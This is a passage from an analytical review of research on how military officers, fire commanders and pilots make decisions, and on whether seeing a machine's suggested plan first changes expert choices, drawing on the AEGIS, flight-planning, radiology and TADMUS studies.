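AEGIS is the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships against air attack. The USS Vincennes carried it. Officers use it from the combat information center, a room where the crew tries to identify every nearby aircraft and vessel. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced AEGIS personnel about 14 incidents based on real problems in the fleet, and found 183 decisions.

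In 103 of the 183 decisions, or 56%, the officer was deciding what was going on. A longer 1996 account of the study, co-written by Klein, stresses that understanding the situation was the officers' main concern. That is true by a modest margin, since the other 80 decisions were presumably about what to do. More strikingly, the officers compared several courses of action in only 5% of those 80, which would be about four decisions.

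In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) attribute 87% of the work of assessing a situation to feature matching and 12% to story generation.

In feature matching, the officer compares what the sensors show with patterns he remembers. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain that this is hard because threatening and harmless aircraft can share the same features. Crews don't generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they worry more about one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. Speed, course and radar signals can be ambiguous too. An officer with complete information would use about twelve clues, and two or three are seldom enough to tell whether an aircraft is a threat.

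Officers switch to story generation when the clues conflict or some are missing. Suppose an aircraft flies towards the ship and doesn't respond to radio warnings. The pilot may be attacking, he may only want to harass the ship, or he may not have a radio that can receive the warnings. The officer tries to find the story that explains the most evidence, as the Israeli general did with the Libyan airliner.

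Morrison and colleagues report that, when deciding how to act, officers recognised a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement 94% of the time and worked out a general strategy from experience the other 6%. These figures are close to the 95% and 5% in Kaempf's study, but the categories differ, because an officer can work out a strategy without comparing it to another one.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence of intuition than it may seem. A fire captain can do anything he can think of with his crew and equipment. But on a warship, Hutchins and colleagues note, the ship's orders and the political situation largely determine whether the crew may engage a contact, watch it or leave it alone. Planners have already chosen the responses and written them down, so the officer's job is to recognise which one applies.

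The AEGIS officers came closer than the fire officers to choosing from options that someone else supplied, which is mildly encouraging for the view that machines can support commanders' judgment. But the officers had learned and practised those responses long before they needed them, so the response came to mind as they read the situation. A plan that a machine has just generated, by contrast, is new to the commander.

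Morrison and colleagues also tested experienced crews in a simulator, and most of the errors they list were mistakes about what was happening. Crews confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and held on to an early view of whether a contact was a threat despite new information. Klein's explanation of the Vincennes shootdown rests on confused track numbers, while the Navy's investigators blamed something very like holding on to an early view. The tests show that competent crews make both kinds of mistake, but they don't establish which explanation is right. The researchers knew about the Vincennes when they designed the scenarios, and may have been looking for such errors.

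In 1987, the year before the Vincennes incident, the captain of the USS Stark made the opposite mistake. He thought an approaching aircraft was harmless and didn't engage it, and its attack killed dozens of his crew. Both captains went wrong in identifying the aircraft, not in ranking the available actions. Once each had decided what the aircraft was, the action more or less followed.

### Staffs and generals

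Thordsen, Galushka and colleagues (1990), in *A Knowledge Elicitation Study of Military Planning*, studied planners in three US Army exercises. They taped the most realistic one, a computer-driven exercise at Fort Hood, Texas, and analysed five hours of planning in detail. Only one of the 27 decisions involved comparing several options, although comparison ought to be most common in a headquarters, which has specialists to draft the plans and hours to weigh them.

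| Who decided | Decisions | Compared actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fire officers, 1985 | 156 | 12% |
| Tank lieutenants in training | 55 | 33% |
| AEGIS officers | about 80 | 5% |
| Planners at Fort Hood | 27 | 4% |

The planners compared options the least, although they had the most time, and the lieutenants, who had seconds, compared them the most. Experience explains this pattern better than time does, since hurry alone would have produced the opposite.

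But the count from Fort Hood, one case in 27, is imprecise. The true share could be nearly 20% even if the decisions were independent, and they weren't, because the same people made them on the same afternoon. The count also gives every decision equal weight. Most decisions in a headquarters concern part of a plan, such as where to put the artillery or which road the supplies will use. A staff that follows the textbook compares its three whole plans only once, so that comparison would make up just 4% of the count even if it were the most important decision of the day.

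The Fort Hood planners also relied mostly on information they already had, and never asked the intelligence officer what the enemy was doing. Exercises may make people less curious, since they know the enemy's actions were scripted. Even so, the result should worry anyone who trusts recognition, because the planners' first ideas could be no better than the information they started with.

Pascual and Henderson, at Britain's Defence Research Agency, studied command staff in controlled simulations and also reported evidence of naturalistic decision making. Simulations let researchers control what the staff know, but they remove most of what makes real decisions frightening.

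The best recent evidence on senior commanders is a Danish study, Sjøgren's *What Military Commanders do and how they do it* (2022), which draws on interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers. They said that the staff runs the planning process and the commander makes the key decisions by professional judgement. They valued structured planning but saw its limits. Sjøgren argues that a staff left to itself becomes mechanical, looking for control and an optimal answer, and that a commander has to step in so that the enemy can't predict the plan from the textbook.

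This doesn't show that generals decide as fire captains do, though it is often taken to. "Professional judgement" can include comparing options, as when a general reads three staff plans, weighs them for an hour and picks the second. Sjøgren interviewed commanders about how they understand their role, and didn't break particular decisions into points and code them. Commanders also have an interest in describing command as something a staff can't do without them.

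For his thesis, *The last refuge of the unimaginative* (2023), Sjøgren also observed a NATO division headquarters through a one-year training cycle. He found that staff officers mostly applied doctrine mechanically, and that when a plan departed from it, the commander had played a key part. His observations support what the commanders had told him.

The fieldwork also found that routines and PowerPoint templates helped determine what the plans looked like, an influence commanders would be unlikely to mention in an interview. In *War, PowerPoint, and hypnotised chickens* (2023), Sjøgren argues that such tools aren't neutral, because they carry the belief that war is a management problem with a best solution. A template with three columns encourages planners to list three courses of action, even if they don't have three ideas. Sjøgren's *Entering the war machine* (2025) describes a multinational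 headquarters that concentrated more on processing, or "feeding the beast", than on creative thinking.

Even without AI, therefore, the staff's habits and formats have already narrowed a plan by the time it reaches a modern general. Supporters of course-of-action generators could fairly say that the machine would replace a template rather than an inspired idea. In Sjøgren's account, the commander's own idea still matters because it pulls the plan away from the template.

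### Cameras on helmets

All the evidence so far relies heavily on people's accounts of their own decisions. A 2015 study by Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, a British fire officer and psychologist, and her colleagues relied on such accounts less. Incident commanders from six UK fire and rescue services wore helmet cameras at 33 incidents. The researchers coded the footage independently. They also played it back to the commanders, who described what they had been deciding as they watched.

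An officer who watches his own footage is less likely to forget what he saw or mix up the order of events, though he may still invent a reason for something he sees himself do. The camera also records the actual sequence, whereas an interviewer in 1985 had to rely on an officer's account of it.

The commanders usually went straight from assessing the situation to acting, although British guidance at the time assumed that they would form a plan in between. This held across incidents with different levels of risk and time pressure, though it varied with the commander's experience. These findings match those of the 1985 study and count against the suspicion that the earlier officers had deliberated but forgotten doing so. They also add to the evidence that time pressure isn't the main reason people skip comparing options.

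Studies differ on what happens between recognising a situation and acting on it. Klein's officers described what they expected to happen and, in difficult cases, mental simulation. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found little evidence that commanders thought ahead about the consequences of their actions.

Part of this gap may come from the choice of incidents. Klein and colleagues asked for unusual ones, where an officer had more reason to stop and imagine, while a camera also records ordinary calls, which in Klein's model need no simulation. The gap in expectancies is harder to explain, because in the model recognition always supplies them. Officers may have had expectancies without putting them into words. The captain in the hot, quiet house couldn't have listed his before they failed. Or the 1985 officers, who knew how their stories ended, may have credited themselves with more foresight than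 they'd had.

The commander at the river benefited from starting with a blank screen largely because of her expectancies. If real commanders often act without expectancies, they lose less by starting from the machine's plan.

However, foresight seems to be trainable. In experiments that Cohen-Hatton published with Robert Honey the same year, some commanders learned to ask themselves three questions once they had thought of an action: what they wanted to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefit was worth the risk. They then dealt with a house fire, a road accident and a burning skip in virtual reality. Other commanders faced the same scenes on a training ground, and in a last experiment crews fought a live house fire. Commanders with the standard training again tended to go straight from gathering information to acting. Those who had learned the questions were more likely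 to form an explicit plan and to anticipate what would come next. They didn't have to list options, because the questions apply to whatever action the commander has already thought of.

### What doctrine made of it

In the late 1990s Klein and John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, turned the research into a planning method for military staffs called the recognitional planning model. The commander studies the mission and names one course of action. The staff works out the details and then wargames the plan, looking for reasons it would fail. They fix the flaws they can, and if they find one they can't fix, the commander proposes another course of action. When the plan holds up, the staff writes the orders.

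This is serial evaluation with more people. In the opening bridge example, the commander would choose the route through the woods, and the staff would spend the afternoon working out what could go wrong there, whereas under the standard process they would spend much of it drafting the road and river plans and filling in the table.

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and researcher, similarly argued that a planning process should contain only steps necessary to the decision, because an opponent is also trying to decide quickly. He wrote that experienced commanders decide by recognition and mental simulation, whatever the planning manuals prescribe. He developed his own method for the Swedish armed forces and ran experiments on it. In the United States, Karol Ross and colleagues described trials of the recognitional planning model in 2004. Thunholm and Ross's team both reported that planning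 this way was faster.

The method is probably faster, since it removes several steps. It is harder to know how well it works when the commander's first idea is poor. A staff that has polished only one plan may find the flaw late or talk itself out of seeing it, and it has no second plan to fall back on. To test this, researchers would need to give commanders problems on which the obvious answer is wrong, and have judges score the plans without knowing how the staff had produced them. Klein, Schmitt and Thunholm all co-authored the 2004 article, so it would also help if people with no stake in the method ran the tests.

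The US Marine Corps accepted the research early, partly because Schmitt drafted some of its main manuals. *Command and Control* (1996) describes intuition as the better approach for most tactical and operational decisions. *Warfighting* (1997) is more cautious, associating intuitive decisions with lower levels and fluid situations, and the comparison of several options with higher levels and deliberate planning. This is a fair summary of the evidence, except that the result at Fort Hood does not fit it.

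The US Army kept comparing courses of action as its standard method, with exceptions. Its 2023 handbook on the planning process lets a commander who is very short of time direct a single course of action. For decisions during a battle, Army doctrine also has a shorter procedure, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process, in which leaders skip the comparison and look for a timely and workable answer within the existing order.

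These exceptions depend on how much time a commander has, whereas the research suggests they should depend on his experience. The handbook's rule lets a newly promoted commander with twenty minutes go with his first idea, though his is the least likely to be reliable. It also expects a veteran with two days to develop alternatives, although evidence from chess masters suggests that his first idea may well be the best he will have. A rule based on experience would be hard to write, and harder to apply to officers who overestimate their experience, whereas a rule based on time applies to everyone in the same way.

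Doctrine may not change much in practice. Roth argues that armed forces tend to see intuition as a source of error and try to remove the risk with rational analysis. Wallin, in *Rethinking military planning*, calls for a return to commanders who lead the process themselves in battle and think aloud. He fears that staffs trained in slower wars will produce orders that arrive "too late and too long". He argues from what high-intensity war requires and does not measure what commanders do. But he would not need to call for a return to commander-led decisions if headquarters already worked that way.

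### Fast decisions and slow ones

The case that officers choose by recognition is strong when they have met many similar situations, have minutes or less to decide, and can give the order themselves. These conditions applied to the AEGIS officers, who rarely compared options, and to the British fire commanders, who seldom planned explicitly. Nobody has produced a comparable study in which experienced people under these conditions mostly listed options and ranked them.

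People are less likely to choose as fire officers do when a situation is new to them. The pumping station chiefs and the tank lieutenants often deliberated in such situations, and some senior officers would do the same in a major war. Others would use an analogue, as the lieutenants did, but about half of the lieutenants' analogues failed to some degree.

A fire captain who recognises the type of fire can simply give an order, but a division commander has to persuade a staff, a superior and perhaps several allies, who will want reasons. Comparing courses of action supplies those reasons even when the comparison didn't produce the choice, which would explain why Brender found staffs adding two throwaway options to a plan they already favoured. A researcher who watches a headquarters fill in its comparison table therefore can't tell whether the comparison affected the decision.

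For these slower decisions, the evidence consists of one taped exercise, some simulations, and interviews and fieldwork that weren't designed to count how often commanders compared options. It suggests that senior commanders put a good deal of their own judgement into plans. It doesn't establish that they take the first workable plan, so the claim that generals decide like fire captains goes beyond the evidence.

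The level of command also affects where a machine could interfere with a commander's judgment. On a warship, the actions are mostly settled in advance, so a machine that suggests one replaces little of the officer's judgment. A machine that labels an aircraft "hostile" replaces much more, because identifying the aircraft is the part of the job the officer does by recognition. In a land headquarters, the commander uses recognition mainly when he gives guidance, before the staff starts drafting plans. A machine that delivers ten plans before he has given that guidance would reach him at the stage where he relies on recognition.

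## Does seeing the machine's option first change the choice?

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this question, which would randomly assign experienced commanders to see a machine's full plan either before or after forming their own. The closest evidence comes from studies of airline pilots choosing routes around storms, radiologists reading X-rays, and members of the public identifying aircraft. The pilots are most like commanders because they had to judge a whole plan against several goals while the situation was changing.

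### Three versions of one flight planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights with bad weather on the planned route. The pilots were volunteers from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version.

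In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer calculated the altitudes, fuel and arrival times. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also put a route on the map as soon as the case opened, using limits of no turbulence and no rain. The researchers told pilots using the automatic version that they could take the computer's route, keep the original one or make their own.

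All the pilots saw the original route and the same weather maps, which showed current conditions and a one-hour forecast. They said what they were thinking as they worked, and the researchers noted which displays they opened. Unlike the fire officers of 1985, the pilots didn't have to recall afterwards which options they had considered.

The first flight ran from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. A solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route, too high to fly over. All 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route saved fuel by cutting close to the edge of the storm. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose it, as did nine of the ten with the on-request version, but only two of the ten who had to sketch. Six of those who sketched stayed further north. Differences this large would arise by chance fewer than four times in a thousand.

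The pilots' comments show how this happened. A pilot who sketches a route one leg at a time must decide where to turn south towards his destination. To do that, he zooms in on the map and sees how close the shorter leg runs to the forecast storm. Sketchers who saw this began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 looked at the computer's route on the national map and decided it was fine.

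The computer's route spared these pilots the task that would have made them worry. This differs somewhat from the replacement view, in which the route would displace a worry they already had.

Layton and colleagues admit that, as designers, they had behaved much like the pilots with the automatic version. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't noticed that this flight was an example.

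This did no harm, because all of these routes were reasonable. The computer was also better than some pilots at finding the most efficient place to leave the original route. Two of the sketchers turned off too late, which wasted fuel.

### A poor route on the screen

The third flight, from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, was a harder test. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, and some reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's ceiling. The pilot could go west or east, but both routes had problems. With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the computer chose an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged. The software did not account for that because it treated the forecast as certain. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer found a better route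 to the west.

The researchers chose this flight because they knew the automatic suggestion would be poor, though the weather came from real records. Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the same experiment, gives the counts.

| Version | Took the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route |
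|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith and colleagues write that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this compares four pilots out of ten with one out of ten. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues give significance tests for several other comparisons but not for this one. They would have needed about 32 pilots per design to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 40%. The result is a reason to worry about automatic suggestions, but a poor measure of how much damage they do. There is much stronger evidence that suggestions changed the pilots' choices on the first flight, where the change was harmless.

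The order of the four cases, which was the same for every pilot, may also have mattered. Pilots with the automatic version saw two good suggestions before the poor one, so some of their willingness to accept the eastern route may have come from trust in the computer that they developed on the earlier flights. Seeing mostly good suggestions is realistic, since people would soon stop using a tool that was usually wrong.

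The right-hand column of the table is more surprising, because it shows that the pilots who saw a route at once looked at the most alternatives. The difference is statistically significant. If they had simply trusted the computer, they should have looked at the fewest. Nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route, and four of the ten still took the bad one.

One of these pilots, called A9 in the study, compared the eastern route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it, but the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected that route and took the computer's. Several others also dropped the western route because of one fault, saw no other possibility, and went back to the computer's route. They showed no sign of asking what would happen if the storms on either side of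 it grew.

The psychologist Amos Tversky called this way of choosing elimination by aspects. People discard an option as soon as it fails on one point, without asking whether it is better overall. The computer's route was certain to pass a check for forecast turbulence, because the software had searched for a route without any. But the forecast might be wrong, and the display gave no figure for that risk. A commander could have the same problem with a ranked list of battle plans. If she compares her own plan with the machine's on losses and speed, the machine's will usually look better, because the software is designed to improve those two measures.

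Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The pilots did check, but they looked harder for faults in the alternative than in the suggestion. The term wrongly implies that they didn't bother to check, which would make telling them to check more the obvious remedy.

Unlike the commander at the river, who stopped at the first acceptable option, these pilots looked at routes besides the computer's. The computer's route had an advantage because they could fall back on it. In the same way, a conscientious commander could draft her own plan, find something wrong with it, and fall back on the machine's.

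When the researchers talked the case over with A9 afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route he had rejected. S6, a pilot with the sketching version, also chose the eastern route and later said the western one was clearly better, but he had no suggestion from the computer. He had picked each waypoint to avoid the nearest storm and never asked whether the route as a whole made sense. A9's change of mind therefore doesn't by itself show that the computer led him to act against his own judgment. Both men may have seen the problem more clearly once they no longer had to solve it.

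Six of the ten pilots with the automatic version rejected the poor route. So did C8, a pilot with the on-request version who asked for a route with no turbulence or rain and got the same eastern suggestion. He drew a western route, found he could avoid the turbulence by flying part of it higher, and spent a long time studying how the weather was moving. He chose the western route but expected that he might have to change it as the weather developed. He had kept his own expectations about the flight, which A9 apparently had not.

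But avoiding the computer's route didn't guarantee a good one. One sketcher went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route, which a pilot in a hurry might not have had time to do.

### When the computer was right

The results of the second flight favored the machine. On this flight, from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, pilots could pass north or south of a line of storms. South looked better on the map because the storm there seemed smaller, but that route had headwinds, while the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Only one pilot with the on-request version went south, and none with the automatic version did.

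Exploring more didn't keep the sketchers from making mistakes. Eight of them drew routes on both sides of the storms, compared with four of the pilots who had the automatic version. But three sketchers never opened the wind map, so they didn't know why the southern route was slow.

Pilots with the on-request version were even less curious, and only three of the ten looked at the winds. Nine still went north, so at least six made a good choice without knowing one of the main reasons it was good. If the wind had changed, they would have had no expectancy to compare it with, and so no warning.

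On the last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the suggestion made little difference. The computer proposed passing north of a single storm near Dallas, which was about three minutes quicker than going south and used slightly less fuel. But the storm was moving north-east, and pilots normally prefer to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. Seven pilots with the automatic version went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, and chance could easily produce that gap. A third of the pilots chose the southern route.

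Layton and colleagues think the suggestion mattered less here because there were fewer possible routes. The pilots may also have had a familiar rule for this situation and been ready to apply it whatever was on the screen. That would support the view that experienced people can treat a machine's option as evidence and still use their own judgment. We can't tell from one flight which explanation is right.

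### What the pilots' experiment varied

The experiment did not test the effect of order, because no version asked pilots to settle on their own route before showing them the computer's. In the sketching version, the computer never suggested a route.

The on-request version was the closest to having the commander choose first, because the pilot had to look at the map and set his limits before the computer produced a route. On the first flight, for example, pilot C3 saw at once that he wanted to go north, then asked for a route and said it was about what he had had in mind. Yet pilots with this version accepted the computer's route nearly as often as those who saw one immediately. On the first flight, nine pilots in each group accepted it. On the third, three did with the on-request version and four with the immediate one.

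With ten pilots in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of order. But the larger differences on the first two flights were between pilots who had to build a route themselves and pilots who could get one from the computer. A commander who looks at the map, thinks "go round the north" and then asks the computer for a plan may be hardly better protected than one who sees the computer's plan first. To be better protected, she may need to work out her own idea in enough detail to see where it might fail.

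Like commanders, these pilots were experienced and had a complete plan to judge. But they had a little over 20 minutes for each flight, since training took up about half of the three-hour session. A commander under fire might rely more on the first plan because she has no time to draw up another, or she might act on what she recognises before she has read the plan. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely. The storms also moved regardless of what the pilots did, while an enemy may react to the plan.

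Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between how well the pilots did and how much or what kind of flying they had done. This is slight evidence against the idea that expertise protects people from poor suggestions, but nearly everyone in the sample was very experienced, so the study couldn't show how the pilots would have compared with novices.

### The dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with the same tool and design, this time with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and help crews change them on the way.

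*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith and colleagues, 1997) covers both the pilots and the dispatchers. It reports that a computer's suggestion, when it came early in a person's own thinking, could influence how they assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives. A poor early suggestion could push them strongly towards a poor decision. Designers who know that their software will sometimes fail usually count on a person to catch the failure, but this result suggests that the software can weaken the person's ability to do so.

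The influence on a commander's assessment of the situation matters most, because she judges every plan, including her own, against that assessment.

Repeating the experiment with dispatchers makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one group of pilots. But the repeat used the same four flights, so the evidence that people accept a poor route still comes from a single weather pattern over Texas. Testing another 27 people on that pattern can't show how often people would accept a different bad suggestion.

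### Before or after reading the X-ray

Researchers in medicine have directly varied when people see the machine's option. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at 60% or more.

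Some of the radiologists saw the AI's estimates together with the X-ray, which is a machine-first arrangement. The others had to record their own answers before pressing a button to reveal the estimates, and could then revise their answers. This corresponds to a commander-first arrangement.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often than those who saw it first, whether or not the AI was right. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the machine-first group to anchor on the AI, and it did. They were more surprised by how rarely the answer-first group changed a provisional answer when the AI disagreed. People can apparently anchor on their own first answer as well as on a machine's. The researchers cite earlier work in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even when the reversal improved the result.

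The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but agreeing with it more often helped the machine-first group only marginally, because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a radiologist and the AI disagree about 100 findings, and the AI is right about 60 of them. She accepts the AI's answer 30% of the time if she answers first and 50% of the time if she sees the AI's answer first. In both cases, she is equally likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong. Seeing the AI's answer first then corrects 12 more of her mistakes but adds eight of the AI's, for a net gain of four correct answers. If the AI had been right about only 40 of the 100, there would have been a net loss of four.

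On this reading, people who form their own idea before seeing the machine's advice give that advice less weight but don't judge it any better. This helps when they are better than the machine and hurts when they are worse. It therefore makes sense for commanders to form their own idea first on the kinds of problem where their experience is a good guide.

The anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the dog. That is encouraging for commanders, whose decisions often have similar stakes. The radiologists may have looked harder when a mistake could kill the dog, or they may have been surer of what such findings look like.

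Answering first didn't take longer overall either, which matters because speed is the main argument for showing the machine's option first. But ticking a provisional answer is quick for someone who has to study the X-ray anyway, while a commander who must draft a plan before seeing the machine's could lose several minutes.

Answering first also had a drawback: radiologists who did so and then disagreed with the AI were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, though disagreeing with an accurate tool should ideally make people more cautious. They seem to have become committed to what they had already written down. They also rated the AI as less useful, and commanders who reacted the same way might stop consulting it.

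The study is small, with only nine or ten people in each group if the researchers divided them evenly, and the 1,320 answers each radiologist gave don't make up for that. Only 91 of the findings, about 7%, were present, and every answer was set to "no" at the start, so someone who left every answer unchanged would have been right 93% of the time. The researchers also favoured X-rays on which experts had disagreed, to make anchoring easier to detect, so the effect of order may be smaller in routine work.

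Reading an X-ray produces a label rather than a plan, so the study is closer to the warship officer deciding whether an aircraft is hostile than to the battalion commander choosing where to cross a river. Unlike most such experiments, though, it tested real experts doing their own job.

Experiments with members of the public give mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues review three with designs similar to their own. In one, people who made a provisional prediction before seeing the AI's became slightly more accurate. In another, by some of the same researchers, the order made no detectable difference to anchoring or accuracy. In the third, people who answered first accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes.

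A 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate* by Selin Everett and colleagues, also found little effect of order. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. In both AI arrangements, the software also compared its opinion with the clinician's and commented on the differences, which may have weakened any effect of order.

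This trial is good evidence that an expert can gain from a strong machine whether they see its answer before or after forming their own. It can't show what happens when a machine that is usually right is badly wrong in a particular case, as happened over Texas. An average of 85% could hide a few cases in which doctors gave up a correct diagnosis because of the AI's answer, and those could be the cases that matter to a commander.

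The form of the advice may matter as well as its timing. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports research in which doctors seemed to rely too much on AI that pointed to a particular area of an X-ray. A plan on a map is at least as specific, since it shows which unit goes where.

People can also err by rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, discusses this tendency, called algorithm aversion, alongside automation bias. It also identifies vulnerabilities specific to trainees.

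### Identifying aircraft

The largest military-themed experiment used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After answering, people could see advice from a human analyst or an AI and change their answer.

How much people relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about AI in general. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too readily. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves.

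If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them worse at judging its advice. But the participants were members of the public with no experience of identifying aircraft, so they had little to recognise. The experiment offers some evidence about who relies on AI, but because everyone answered before seeing the advice, it did not test whether showing the AI's answer first would have made them rely on it more.

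Trained people can accept a false alarm even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning while the other instruments showed a normal engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and about two thirds later remembered supporting signs that hadn't been there.

The pilots' false memories resemble the Vincennes crew's report that the airliner was descending. The pilots would have said, sincerely, that other signs had confirmed the warning. This study comes closer than the others to testing experts under time pressure, but a fire warning calls for a well-known drill, so the pilots had no plan to assess and no reason to think of one themselves.

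There is less evidence on serving officers. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that critics of military decision aids often cite automation bias and action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. They also argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI doesn't automatically apply to another. This matters here because tools that label aircraft, flag shadows on lungs or write battle plans may all mislead people, but not necessarily equally often or for the same reasons.

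Wood and colleagues cite research by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, on how AI affects strategic-level decisions in the American military. Strategic decisions normally involve many people and allow time for argument, so the size of any effect at that level wouldn't show how much a plan that appears in eight seconds influences a battalion commander.

The Air Force's sprints already have most of what a direct test would need. The organisers could show half the crews the software's plan at once and ask the other half to write down their own plan before seeing it. The flights to Joliet and San Antonio suggest that the test should include some problems where the software's plan is right for a reason crews are likely to miss, and others where the plan is wrong but presented with confidence.

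## Which aids keep the commander's recognition in use?

Officers often test plans that somebody else thought of, as staffs do in the recognitional planning model and in a premortem, so a commander can imagine a machine's plan step by step. But to do it well she has to understand causes and effects, such as why the guards are at the bridge, how they will react under fire, and what would make them run. A machine's plan doesn't explain these, so she has to work them out herself.

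In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the same problem using two kinds of display. A command display shows what to do, such as "engage", without giving reasons. A status display shows what is going on and why action might be needed. The paper cites research by Andre and Wickens in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with status displays. Someone with a command display has to reason backwards from the recommended response to a situation that would justify it.

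Reasoning backwards from a plan can hide a misreading of the situation. Suppose the commander at the river sees the plan to rush the bridge and asks what would make it a good plan. The obvious answer is that the enemy is short of troops and could spare only a dozen guards. That fits what the scouts saw, so she is satisfied. A trap would fit the scouts' report equally well, but she won't think of one by asking this question, because nobody who suspected a trap would suggest rushing the bridge.

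She would do better to ask what she should see if the plan is right. If the enemy is just short of troops, the guards should call for help when she attacks, and there should be no explosives under the bridge. If it is a trap, there should be explosives, and perhaps guns aimed at the far bank. She can send scouts to check before she commits the battalion. British fire commanders who learned to ask themselves what they expected to happen anticipated more, though the researchers tried the questions only on the commanders' own ideas. People don't always test their own ideas well either, as the lieutenant's mistake with the ladder belt shows.

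### The Navy's air-defence display

After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. One of its products was a decision aid for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who works with the captain to decide whether to fire.

Hutchins and colleagues first tested six pairs of experienced officers on simulations of the existing equipment. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important contacts in each. The researchers counted an average of 14 errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment, and the officers took only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Often they had run out of attention or memory. To notice that an aircraft was descending, for instance, an officer had to remember its altitude from a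 minute earlier and subtract. On the Vincennes, five people at separate displays had got this wrong.

Marvin Cohen, who helped develop the recognition/metacognition model, had argued in the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues that aids should support better versions of the strategies people already prefer. Navy officers mostly matched an aircraft's features to familiar patterns, and built stories when the features conflicted, so the Navy's designers made a display that helped with both.

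Suppose an aircraft takes off and heads for the ship. A track summary lists its speed, course and altitude, and the computer's assessment of whether it is a threat. A track history plots its altitude against distance, so the officer can see a descent at a glance, and marks how far each side's weapons can reach. A response manager has a bar for each planned action, such as warning the aircraft or jamming its radar. The bar starts where the action becomes useful and ends where it would be too late, and a pointer moves along as the aircraft gets closer.

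These three panels are for decisions that officers have to make in seconds. For harder cases, a panel called basis for assessment lists the evidence that the aircraft is a threat, the evidence that it isn't, and the assumptions each conclusion requires. If one assumption is that the aircraft is carrying a weapon, the officer could send a friendly aircraft to look. Another panel uses coloured squares to show how closely the aircraft matches typical threats and non-threats. The last panel ranks all the contacts by urgency and posts alerts.

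The actions in the response manager come from the ship's battle orders, which the officers have already practised, and not from the computer. But the computer does label aircraft as threats or non-threats, so the design relies on the officer looking at the evidence behind the label.

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the aid with eight expert teams. Each team faced two scenarios with only its usual displays and two with the aid added, and the researchers varied the order. At set times they asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts with the aid early and midway through a scenario. The aid made no difference late in a scenario, when the dangerous contacts may have been obvious without it. Teams were also significantly more likely to take defensive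 actions in time when they had the aid.

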